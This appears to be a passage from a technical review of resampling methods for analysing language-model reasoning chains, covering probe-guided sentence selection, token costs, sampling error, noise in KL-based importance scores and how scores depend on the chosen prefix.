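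The team then had the model propose several sentences at each step and kept the one with the best probe score. This changed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's behaviour considerably. For example, it raised the model's preference for short-term rewards from 46% to 89% or lowered it to 5%. The text stays on-policy because the model wrote every candidate. But the intervention selects sentences and does not change the activations, so it shows that the probe's direction predicts the outcome but not that it causes the outcome.

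### The number of samples and the choice of prefix

Resampling requires generating many tokens. Chains in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, generating 100 continuations per sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens for one chain. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, generated 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models.

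The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. For an outcome with a true probability p, the standard error after n continuations is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 continuations, 12.5 for the 16 used in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), and 16 for ten. Kortukov and colleagues report that one chain beginning "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of complying with a request, against 40% for one beginning "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, that is seven that comply against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

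Noise also inflates importance scores, because KL divergence cannot be negative. With two common answers and 100 continuations on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average.

Bigelow and colleagues resample at fewer positions and pool samples from neighbouring positions, except across points where the outcome seems to change abruptly. Together, these changes cut the number of tokens to about an eighth, with a small increase in error. However, at the largest jumps, which matter most for an explanation, pooling did slightly worse than the raw data, and resampling at widely spaced positions could miss a jump altogether.

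Each score also applies only to the prefix it was measured on. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they used 500 chains, resampled once per sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé and 1.9 for another. Sentences like "The candidate is John Smith" lowered it by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 for another.

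Late in a chain, almost every sentence scores near zero. In the same experiment, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" answer 99% of the time but had a very small effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The effect of intervening on a feature probably depends on the cut in a similar way, so a feature that appears to have no effect at a late cut may have had a large one 20 sentences earlier. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that models are easier to steer at tokens where they are more uncertain about the outcome.
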